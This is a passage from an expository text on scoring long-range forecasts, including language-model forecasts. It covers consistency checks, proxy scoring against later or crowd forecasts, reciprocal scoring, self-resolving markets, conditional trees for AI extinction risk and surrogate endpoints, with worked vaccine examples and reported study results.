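All the correlations so far come from models that developers had not trained to pass these tests. A simple model of forecasting error shows why the link could weaken if they did. Suppose a question has a real chance of q and a language model's answer is q + B + e. B is an error that is the same however the tester words the question, and e is a random error with variance σ² that differs from one wording to the next. On average,

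excess Brier score = B² + σ²,

squared gap between two wordings = 2σ².

Here the excess Brier score is how much worse the model's expected score is than a correct forecaster's. The gap reveals the random error but contains no information about B. Among models that weren't trained to reduce the gap, weaker ones may have more of both errors, in which case the gap will predict accuracy. But if a developer rewards a small gap, training may reduce only the random error.

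Suppose a model's answers to the vaccine question average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between wordings. The correct forecast is 0.30, so B² is 0.09, σ² is 0.01 and the excess Brier score is 0.10. If training then removes all the random error, the model is perfectly consistent across wordings, but its excess Brier score is still 0.09. A model can also use shortcuts to pass consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes their checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence.

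One program was designed to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts pass certain consistency checks without retraining the model. It asked the model a group of related questions, calculated the prices a profit-seeking trader would set, and used those prices as the new forecasts. It repeated this up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

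When rules require forecasts to add up to one or to follow an order, replacing a model's forecasts with the nearest set that obeys the rules is mathematically guaranteed not to increase their total squared distance from the real probabilities. This is because the real probabilities obey the rules, and so does any mixture of two sets of forecasts that obey them.

The guarantee covers only the total error, not the error of each forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts a 0.40 chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, and the nearest consistent forecasts are 0.45 for both. If the real chances are 0.40 and 0.30, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.025, but the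 first forecast, which was correct, is now off by 0.05.

The expected-evidence check has no such guarantee, because it multiplies forecasts together. Suppose a model correctly answers 0.30 to the vaccine question and 0.40 to the trial question, but gives conditional forecasts of 0.90 and 0.40 for the vaccine question. The trial and conditional forecasts together imply an answer of 0.60 to the vaccine question (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40). Changing the 0.30 to 0.60 would make the model consistent, but it would replace a correct long-range forecast with a wrong one.

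Yuan and colleagues also tested what a consistency reward adds to training on known outcomes. They began with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web but answered related questions separately. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, its probabilities typically added up to a total nearly 0.5 away from 1. A smaller model read the forecasts and reasoning for groups of about seven related questions and revised the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy on resolved questions, consistency within each group, and staying close to the original forecasts.

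The table shows results on 1,587 later questions, as percentage changes from the original forecasts. The last column covers violations of the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to one. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −86% |
| Training without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
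| Training on ten answers to the same question, without related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The reward for consistency made forecasts more consistent but produced no detectable gain in accuracy. The Brier score improved slightly more without it, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.70). Removing GPT-5.1's reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy, although violations fell almost as much. Averaging ten forecasts improved both consistency and accuracy, as expected if random error caused part of the inconsistency. When GPT-5.1 was given its own forecasts and told to reconcile them, it satisfied every rule but became less accurate.

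Kim and colleagues found that training for consistency alone left accuracy almost unchanged. They also compared a trained Llama model's immediate answers with averages over long runs of answers from the untrained model. When the two models had the same number of sample answers in their prompts, the trained model had a better Brier score in five of six comparisons and better calibration in four. Training can therefore help a model state a stable belief without a long run of repeated answers, although none of these questions were about future events.

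These experiments leave open whether a forecaster would find it harder to satisfy a broader set of checks without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail, so that it cannot just learn to pass a fixed list. A developer could also keep some checks out of training and track accuracy on short-range questions. If consistency kept improving while accuracy did not, consistency would no longer be a good measure of progress, at least on short-range questions.

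## Scoring a forecast against a later forecast

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's probabilities only with one another. A tester who wants an outside standard can score today's forecast against a reference forecast, such as next year's forecast of 0.6 or 0.1 for the vaccine, instead of waiting ten years for the outcome.

### The best report is the expected reference

Let q be today's report and R the reference forecast. If the penalty is the squared distance between them, the forecaster should expect

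E[(q − R)²] = (q − E[R])² + Var(R).

Only the first term depends on the report, so the best report is E[R], the expected reference forecast given what the forecaster knows today. The logarithmic score has a similar extension, called cross-entropy, which treats the reference as the probability of a yes:

−R log q − (1 − R) log(1 − q).

Taking the expected value replaces R with E[R], so the best report is again E[R]. Some other penalties give a different answer. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and R, the best report is the median of R. In the vaccine example, the trial will probably fail, so the median is 0.1, and a forecaster who believed 0.30 would do best to report 0.1.

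The expected value of the reference forecast equals the right probability only if the reference is unbiased given today's information. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that the squared penalty is strictly proper if and only if the expected value of the proxy, the stand-in for the outcome, is the true probability. Individual reference forecasts can therefore be wrong, as long as they are right on average.

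A reference can be unbiased for one forecaster and biased for another who knows more. For example, a reference forecaster might misread the trial and say 0 after a success and 0.50 after a failure. These forecasts average 0.30, so anyone who doesn't know the trial result does best to report 0.30, which is the correct forecast given what they know. An insider who knows the result would correctly report 0.60 after a success or 0.10 after a failure. The insider's expected penalty is 0.24, versus 0.06 for someone who says 0.30, so scoring against this reference would rank the better-informed forecaster last.

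### Less noise in exchange for some bias

A good reference forecast makes comparisons more reliable because it varies less than the outcome. The outcome has a variance of 0.21, while the correct year-one forecast has a variance of 0.06. The other 0.15 is uncertainty that the trial leaves unresolved, and it adds only noise to the score of today's forecast.

Suppose a tester compares the correct forecaster with one who says 0.60. The wrong forecaster's score is worse by an average of 0.09, whether the tester scores against the final outcome or the later forecast. But the number of questions needed to detect the difference is proportional to the variance, which is lower with the later forecast, so the number falls from about 37 to about 11. The tester also waits one year instead of ten. For a wrong forecast of 0.35, the number of questions falls from more than 1,300 to about 380.

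These savings depend on the reference being unbiased. Suppose the tester unknowingly uses the reversed forecaster, who says 0.1 after a success and 0.6 after a failure. This reference also has a variance of 0.06, but it averages 0.40, a bias of 0.10. The correct forecaster then has an expected penalty of 0.07, the same as someone who says 0.50. Adding more questions will not show which of the two is better.

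Even so, a biased reference can be the better target when there are few questions. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the probability of a yes from n comparable, independent questions. The average of the outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, while the average of the reversed forecaster's year-one forecasts has one of 0.06/n + 0.01, where 0.01 is the squared bias.

| Comparable questions | Error using outcomes | Error using the biased reference |
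|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| 15 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The two errors are equal at 15 questions. With fewer questions the biased reference is the better target, and with more the outcomes are. In general, the crossover is the difference between the two variances divided by the squared bias, so it would be 60 questions with a bias of 0.05 and 375 with a bias of 0.02.

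The reversed forecaster interprets the trial very badly, but their errors after successes and failures mostly cancel in the average. The developer can't know this from the reference forecasts alone, because measuring the bias requires resolved questions, which are scarce for ten-year forecasts.

### The crowd as a reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the average forecast of a crowd. Witkowski and colleagues first made this average more extreme by replacing a mean forecast m with m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which changes a mean of 0.70 to 0.84.

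They explain the adjustment with a coin that is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads. Two people each flip it once in private and then forecast the chance of heads on the next flip. Someone who sees heads should say 0.68. If both say 0.68, there have been two heads, and the right forecast is about 0.76. But if both watched the same flip, the right forecast is still 0.68. The correct adjustment therefore depends on how much information the crowd's members share, and the wrong adjustment biases the reference.

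Witkowski and colleagues tested this reference on the third year of the Good Judgment Project, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they used the outcomes of 30 questions to judge which forecaster did better, then checked how often the same forecaster scored better on other questions. After correcting for luck in the 30 outcomes, they estimated that proxy scores on 30 questions identify the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes.

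With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues attribute this advantage to the proxy's lower variance, and its worse performance with more questions to its bias. The table above shows the same pattern for a less noisy but biased reference.

The proxy was more useful for predicting scores on the same questions. When the researchers scored forecasters against the crowd on 30 questions, those scores correctly predicted 71% of the time who would do better once the questions resolved. Scores based on the outcomes of 30 other questions predicted this equally well. An organiser could therefore use proxy scores to give better forecasters more weight on questions that are still open.

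Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*), but a new forecaster has no record. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews ways to identify skilled forecasters and ranks agreement with peers second, behind measures of accuracy and ahead of forecasters' behaviour, psychological tests and expertise. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups, and even single forecasters, chosen for their agreement with others can go on to be about as accurate as much larger crowds. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) also aims to find good forecasters sooner.

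The Good Judgment crowd forecast events less than a year away, and its forecasts were good enough to serve as a standard. But if a crowd is badly wrong about the next ten years, scoring people by their agreement with it will pick out those who share its mistake.

### Predicting another group's answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters with strong records into two independent groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. If one group's members expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same research.

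The rule does not guarantee this. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could say zero without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or build a serious model that gives 500 million. Each of these answers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If one person always builds the serious model and the others know it, 500 million is the only equilibrium left. This assumes that everyone who builds a serious model gets the same number.

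In June 2021 Karger and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on whether such prizes make people forecast well. Their analysis covers 1,284 people, recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of Superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery for prizes of the same size. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the lottery group's average is zero and lower is better.

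| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes based on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes based on the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| The 17 Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The two kinds of prize gave nearly identical results on the central forecast (p = 0.40), and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. Outcome-based prizes did somewhat better on the full range, from each person's 5th to 95th percentile (p = 0.03).

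The experiment shows that scoring people against a reference forecast can motivate them almost as well as scoring them against the outcome, but not that the scores would rank them correctly. The panel was also much more accurate than the participants, on questions that resolved within four weeks. Nobody has comparable evidence that any panel is accurate about events ten years away.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 policies or sets of policies would affect the number of deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. Most of these questions could not be resolved, because a country can't both adopt and reject the same policy. The forecasters converged, and Karger and colleagues consider the resulting recommendations sound in hindsight. That later assessment is better evidence than the convergence, because the scoring rule rewards forecasters for converging whether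 or not they are right.

This method can discourage forecasters from reporting private information. Suppose a forecaster learns from a friend that the vaccine trial has succeeded, and so believes the probability is 0.60. The other group doesn't know this and will forecast 0.30, so the forecaster will score best by reporting 0.30 too. To address this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

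Using a later forecast as the reference deals with this problem more directly. Next year everyone will know that the trial succeeded, and the correct forecast will be 0.60, so the forecaster does best to report 0.60 now. Scoring against forecasts from the same day rewards only what others already know or could easily find out, while scoring against next year's forecasts also rewards knowing something early.

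### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that pays its participants without ever observing the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast becomes the reference, r, and a participant who moved the forecast from q′ to q receives

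r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

The payment is positive if q is a better forecast than q′ when both are scored against r. Suppose a participant in a market on the vaccine lowers the forecast from 0.40 to 0.30 before the trial reports. If the trial fails and the last forecast is 0.10, they gain 0.110. If it succeeds and the last forecast is 0.60, they lose 0.111. Since the trial has a 0.6 chance of failing, their expected gain is about 0.02.

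Later participants see each report and may believe it, so a false report can score better than an honest one. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market that starts at 0.50, in which everyone knows that the first participant's private evidence will support either 0.49 or 0.99. It supports 0.49. The only other participant has almost no evidence of their own. If the first participant honestly reports 0.49, their cross-entropy score is −0.693 (closer to zero is better). If they falsely report 0.99, the other participant believes them and gives nearly the same number, so their score is −0.055.

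The solution is to score each person only against someone much further down the line. The last k participants receive a flat fee, so at least k people with evidence of their own come between anyone who receives a score and the end of the market. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the last forecast a participant should expect then differs from their honest belief by at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ.

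Here η is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence has under either outcome, and δ measures how well each person's evidence distinguishes a yes from a no. If each person has a clue that is right 80% of the time, δ is 0.2, and 21 people are enough to keep the difference below 0.01. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, δ is about 0.02 and the formula requires 149 people.

With enough people, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are rational and care only about their expected payment. It also assumes that, before seeing any private evidence, they agree on how likely the outcome is and what each piece of evidence would mean (a common prior). People who disagree about how fast medical regulators work would not satisfy this condition.

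Finally, each person's evidence must be independent of everyone else's, given the outcome. This is a demanding assumption for long-range questions, because most people rely on the same few reports. If 21 participants all learn the result of one vaccine trial, they share a single piece of evidence, so having more participants does not help correct a misleading report.

The scheme also has dishonest equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the same number, so nobody improves on the forecast before theirs and all the payments are zero, which is less than honest participants would expect to earn. In another, everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues do not test the scheme experimentally, but they call for such a test and note that experiments with related schemes have had mixed results.

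### Market prices as a target or a baseline

Public benchmarks could use the previous day's crowd forecast to score questions that are still open. Forecasters could then get a nearly perfect score by copying the market price. Someone who correctly disagreed with the market would lose points until the market price matched their forecast.

ForecastBench, the benchmark introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), now uses market prices in a different way for resolved questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined its scoring code and 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. On the main leaderboard, a forecast q receives an adjusted score of

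(q − y)² − (m − y)²,

where y is the outcome and m is the market price on the day the forecast was due.

The score still judges forecasts against the outcome and uses the market price only as a baseline for difficulty. Because the second term doesn't depend on q, forecasters do best by reporting their honest probability. A forecaster who submits the market price m scores zero, and only one who improves on it gets a negative (better) score. On 57 resolved questions, the Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

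Models also score higher on the benchmark when they see the market price. Its index, according to Epoch AI, runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 when their prompts included a price from ten days before the due date. Submitting that older price unchanged would have scored 70.9. If forecasts were scored against the market price, these models would look much better than they are, and no forecaster could show that the market was wrong.

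### A model's own later forecast as a label

Developers can also use reference forecasts as labels, the target answers in training. Lee and colleagues compare several possible labels for a question asked on a given date: the outcome, the market's forecast on that date, a later market forecast, and the model's own later forecast. The model's forecast from the same date would give it no new information, but a later one reflects the news in between. The model's later forecasts could also serve as labels for questions that no market covers, and even for questions too vague to resolve, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education.

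Some developers combine market forecasts with outcomes. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Halawi and colleagues (2024) that accepts any answer within 15 percentage points of the market forecast in the direction of the actual outcome. If the market forecast is 60% and the event happens, any answer from 60% to 75% counts as correct. This keeps the model's forecasts from becoming too extreme, but it also preserves most of the market's error. For example, if the market forecast were 60% on questions with a real chance of 30%, the midpoint of the accepted range would average 57%.

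To compare labels, Lee and colleagues simulated a question with the same structure as the vaccine example, in which an intermediate event changes the chance of a final yes. The simulated market made errors in both its estimate of the intermediate event's chance and its two conditional forecasts. Some of these errors were the same in every run, and others varied at random. The researchers then averaged N outcomes, N early market forecasts or N later market forecasts, and measured how far each average was from the true probability.

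The early market forecasts varied least and were the best label when N was small. Outcomes were noisy but unbiased, so they were best when N was large. The later market forecasts were in between in both noise and bias, and could be the best label at moderate N, particularly when the market was very unsure how likely the intermediate event was.

The vaccine example shows why. Suppose a market's conditional forecasts are both right, but it puts the trial's chance of success at 0.8. Its forecast today is then 0.50. Next year its forecast will be 0.6 if the trial succeeds and 0.1 if it fails. Trials like this one succeed 40% of the time, so next year's forecasts will average 0.30. Today's forecast is therefore 0.20 too high, and averaging many such forecasts would not remove the error. Observing the trials corrects the market's error about them, but it would not correct an error in the conditional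 forecasts.

Lee and colleagues trained no model in the simulation, and they chose the sizes of the errors to illustrate the trade-off. The simulation therefore shows that a later forecast can be the best label, but not how often it is. They warn that if a model forecasts badly, its own later forecasts may be too noisy to use.

They also suggest using later market forecasts that have moved close to 0 or 1, provided the market is well calibrated. Selecting questions this way can create a bias even if every forecast is correct. In the earlier example of events with a 5% chance of happening in each of ten years, the only near-certain forecasts after five years are for events that have already happened. A developer who keeps only those questions will label them all 1, although the right forecast at the start was 0.401.

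### Forecasters who influence the target, and errors they share with it

A forecaster who is penalized for disagreeing with their own later reports does best by never changing their forecast, which brings the penalty to zero. The correct forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.06 in the first year alone.

Adding the final outcome only partly solves the problem. Suppose the forecaster reports once today and once after the trial. The tester scores the first report against the second and the second against the outcome, then adds the penalties. The correct forecaster expects a total of 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21, and so does someone who says 0.30 both times. A forecaster who moves only halfway, to 0.45 after a success or 0.20 after a failure, expects 0.015 + 0.165 = 0.18, the lowest possible expected total. This rule therefore rewards the slow reaction to news that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts.

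The problem arises because the second report, made after the trial, affects both penalties. A developer can avoid this by holding that report fixed while adjusting the first one towards it, as learning algorithms that chain such targets do. The second report is then scored only against the outcome, and the best reports are again 0.6 and 0.1.

Fixing the target does not remove errors that the forecaster and the reference share. Suppose a crowd makes the same mistake as the forecaster who starts from 0.60 but updates correctly on the trial, so that its forecasts next year average about 0.50. Today's correct forecast of 0.30 is 0.20 away from that average, while the crowd's 0.60 is only 0.10 away. A typical member of the crowd therefore beats the correct forecaster by about 0.03 per question in squared error against the crowd's later forecasts. A language model scored against its own later forecasts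 has the same problem if whatever misled it the first time still misleads it, as it may.

Waiting longer can reduce a shared error like this one, because more evidence would bring the crowd's average closer to the correct figure. But waiting for the trial does not help if the crowd is wrong about how often vaccines come into general use after such trials, since the trial result contains no information about that.

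## Questions that resolve earlier and bear on the final outcome

As the vaccine example showed, a long-range forecast is the sum, over the answers to an early question, of each answer's probability times its conditional forecast:

0.30 = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1.

A question with more possible answers adds one product for each.

Once the trial result is known, a tester can score the 0.4 forecast against it. The result also shows which conditional forecast applies, but not whether that forecast is right. If the trial succeeds, 0.6 becomes the forecast for the remaining nine years, and only the final outcome can test it. The 0.1 forecast can then never be scored, because it applies only if the trial fails.

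The early resolution tests the forecaster's probability of success, but errors in the untested conditional forecasts can affect today's forecast more. The two conditional forecasts are 0.5 apart, so if the probability of success is 0.10 too high, today's forecast is only 0.05 too high. If both conditional forecasts are 0.10 too high, today's forecast is also 0.10 too high.

### How informative an early question is

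The informativeness of an early question is the amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty about the final outcome, on average. The vaccine trial removes 0.06 of the initial 0.21 in p(1 − p), or 29%. For any yes-or-no question, the expected reduction is

s(1 − s)(a − b)²,

where s is the probability of a yes, and a and b are the conditional forecasts after a yes and a no. For the trial, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.06.

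A question can resolve on schedule and beyond dispute but have no value because its answer wouldn't change the long-range forecast. For example, the forecast for the vaccine is 0.30 whether or not the sponsor announces the trial's results on a Monday, so a − b is zero. A forecaster could answer hundreds of such questions well without revealing anything about their ten-year forecast.

Questions about dramatic events often score badly too, because the events are unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that regulators will ban this type of vaccine next year, a ban would reduce the forecast to zero, but the expected reduction in uncertainty is only about 0.0009. Questions can also overlap, so their values do not simply add up. For example, whether a leading journal publishes the trial bears on the vaccine's prospects today, but may add nothing once the trial's result is known.

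All these figures depend on the forecaster's own probabilities. The reversed forecaster, who misreads the trial, would also calculate a reduction of 0.06. A high value therefore means that the answer to a question would change the forecaster's mind, but not necessarily for the better.

### Conditional trees for AI risk

Forecasting research has focused mostly on finding accurate forecasters and less on choosing questions. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for choosing questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at each early event and shows how the probability of the final outcome changes along each branch.

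The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and its risks. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Because interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, the researchers adjusted some thresholds to make the answers less predictable.

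Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each question, and about 20 minutes on each shortlisted one. For every question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the risk of extinction given a yes. The risk given a no follows from these two numbers and their overall estimate of extinction risk.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question is by the expected improvement in the logarithmic score, which they call the value of information. It equals the expected fall in entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures uncertainty, as p(1 − p) does. They divided this value by the forecaster's starting entropy, so a question that completely settled the outcome would score 100%. The vaccine trial scores 24%.

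The table shows average scores for six of the early questions. The last two come from Metaculus and from the less promising half of the interview questions. A separate group of experts worried about AI risk rated every question except the first.

| Early question | Chance of yes, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed | Chance of yes, experts | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 6.34% | – | – |
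| AI denies many people access to money, voting, movement or other basics by 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| No capable and aligned general AI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 60% | 4.19% |
| AI makes over $1 million a year of purchases by itself by 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

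The superforecasters saw the question about purchases as similar to asking whether the announcement would come on a Monday. They thought it could easily go either way and that the answer would tell them almost nothing about extinction.

Even the best early questions removed only a few percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and single individuals account for much of that. One superforecaster gave the loss of access to basics a 0.5% chance, but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of this person's estimated extinction risk, and the question removed 25% of their uncertainty as measured by entropy. The reduction is only about 5% when measured by p(1 − p), because entropy gives more weight to changes near zero. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18%, and on average would hardly have changed their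 estimates of extinction risk.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular ones about AI on forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 interview questions compared were more informative than all ten popular ones. Part of this advantage may arise because the superforecasters who rated the questions had also helped choose the shortlist. The popular questions had not been filtered this way, and the sites had not set out to find informative ones.

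The ranking within the shortlist is much less reliable. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and each expert answered only a few questions. The purchases question was picked at random from those that had done badly in the first round, but the experts ranked it second of the seven they rated for 2030.

To deal with overlap, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. If all four events happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. The starting figure had been 0.25% in the main survey, but two of the seven had since raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. Events since the survey, or working through the scenarios, may have changed their minds.

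The institute has posted four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, paired with the question about extinction (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. This would test whether people follow their own conditional forecasts, but not whether those forecasts are right.

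### Agreeing on early questions and disagreeing about the end

Two people can give the same probability to every early event and still disagree about the final outcome, because their conditional forecasts differ. The table compares the correct vaccine forecaster with two others, one who is too optimistic about the trial and one who is too optimistic about what follows it.

| Forecaster | Trial succeeds | Final yes after success | Final yes after failure | Forecast today |
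|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Too optimistic about the trial | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Too optimistic about what follows | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The first optimist agrees with the correct forecaster as soon as the trial's result is known. About 24 independent trials would also be enough to show that 0.8 is the wrong probability of success. The second optimist gets the same score as the correct forecaster on every trial and remains 0.30 too high whatever the result.

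McCaslin and colleagues' second measure, the value of discrimination, is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect after the early question resolves. It can be negative, since some answers increase disagreement.

Their two groups might respond to the same event by moving their forecasts in opposite directions. The experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The groups gave similar probabilities that a capable and aligned general AI would exist by 2070. If no such AI existed by then, the experts would multiply their risk estimate by about 1.5, and the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI as a sign that no general AI existed, aligned or not.

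More discussion does not necessarily remove such differences. The eight superforecasters had already taken part in a long exchange with people worried about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this exchange among 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed.

### When an early indicator can replace the outcome

Conditional forecasts can be tested on past cases where both the early result and the final outcome are known. Medical researchers rely on such cases when they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that replaces a slower outcome, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. They usually want to learn whether a treatment works, and an indicator that predicts the outcome is not enough to show that.

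Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for this in 1989. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), let A be the treatment, S the early indicator, Y the final outcome and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The indicator is a valid surrogate if

P(Y | A, S, X) = P(Y | S, X).

The criterion is met if, once we know the indicator and the person's earlier characteristics, knowing whether they received the treatment does not help us predict the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) identifies two requirements behind the criterion. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the indicator, and no hidden factor can influence both the indicator and the outcome.

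A single indicator rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed the surrogate index, which combines many early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. It works in three steps:

1. In historical data that include final outcomes, researchers estimate μ(S, X), the expected outcome for each combination of early measurements and earlier characteristics.
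2. In a new experiment, they use each person's early measurements to calculate this prediction.
3. They compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who did not. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the comparison within the experiment must be fair. Second, the early measurements together must satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, the same early measurements and characteristics must imply the same expected outcome in the historical and new cases. Assigning the treatment at random ensures the first assumption but not the other two. Adding measurements can make the second more plausible, and the third becomes harder to defend as the historical data get older.

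The index μ(S, X) is a conditional forecast that researchers estimate from data instead of asking a forecaster. In the vaccine example, they would estimate the 0.6 and the 0.1 from records of older vaccines.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the method by estimating a treatment's effect on a company's revenue over 18 months, first from the surrogate index and later from the actual revenue. With more than one month of early data, the two estimates were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers also used these measures to decide whom to target. Targeting based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

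*Targeting for long-term outcomes* also points out that, if Prentice's criterion holds, the index is less noisy than the outcome because the index leaves out variation unrelated to the treatment. Next year's vaccine forecast has the same advantage over the final outcome.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reports a larger evaluation, based on 200 experiments at Netflix. It examined recall, the share of treatments with a real long-term benefit that the index also identifies. Recall was high enough that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the company would gain more from running additional, shorter tests than it would lose in reliability. This argument works for a company making hundreds of decisions, because its average result matters more than occasional mistakes, but it offers little reassurance to someone with one ten-year question.

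These validations also cover short horizons. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, short-run effects are typically measured after seven days or at the end of an experiment. Many companies can therefore check their index against a new set of final outcomes every few months, while the same check for an index of ten-year outcomes would take ten years.

### The surrogate paradox

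A treatment can improve an indicator that predicts a good outcome and still make the outcome worse. Suppose developers of vaccines like the one in the example try a higher dose. The higher dose makes the one-year trial more likely to succeed, but also causes side effects that appear only after the trial and discourage general use.

| | Standard dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds | 0.40 | 0.60 |
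| General use after success | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| General use after failure | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| General use, as predicted from trial results | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Actual chance of general use | 0.30 | 0.26 |

At either dose, vaccines that succeed in the trial are far more likely to come into general use than those that fail. The higher dose also raises the trial success rate from 0.4 to 0.6. An index built from standard-dose vaccines therefore predicts that the higher dose will raise the chance of general use from 0.30 to 0.40 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). The chance actually falls to 0.26, because the dose affects general use in a way the trial does not measure. This violates Prentice's criterion, since two vaccines with the same trial result have different chances of general use if their doses differ.

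Hidden differences between people can produce the same paradox even if the treatment works only through the indicator. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* describes a change to an online service that increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention. In an invented example, half of the subscribers are keen and half are lukewarm, but the company can't tell them apart. Keen subscribers have a 0.9 chance of staying if they use the service a lot in the first month and a 0.5 chance if they don't. Lukewarm subscribers have a 0.2 chance of staying either way.

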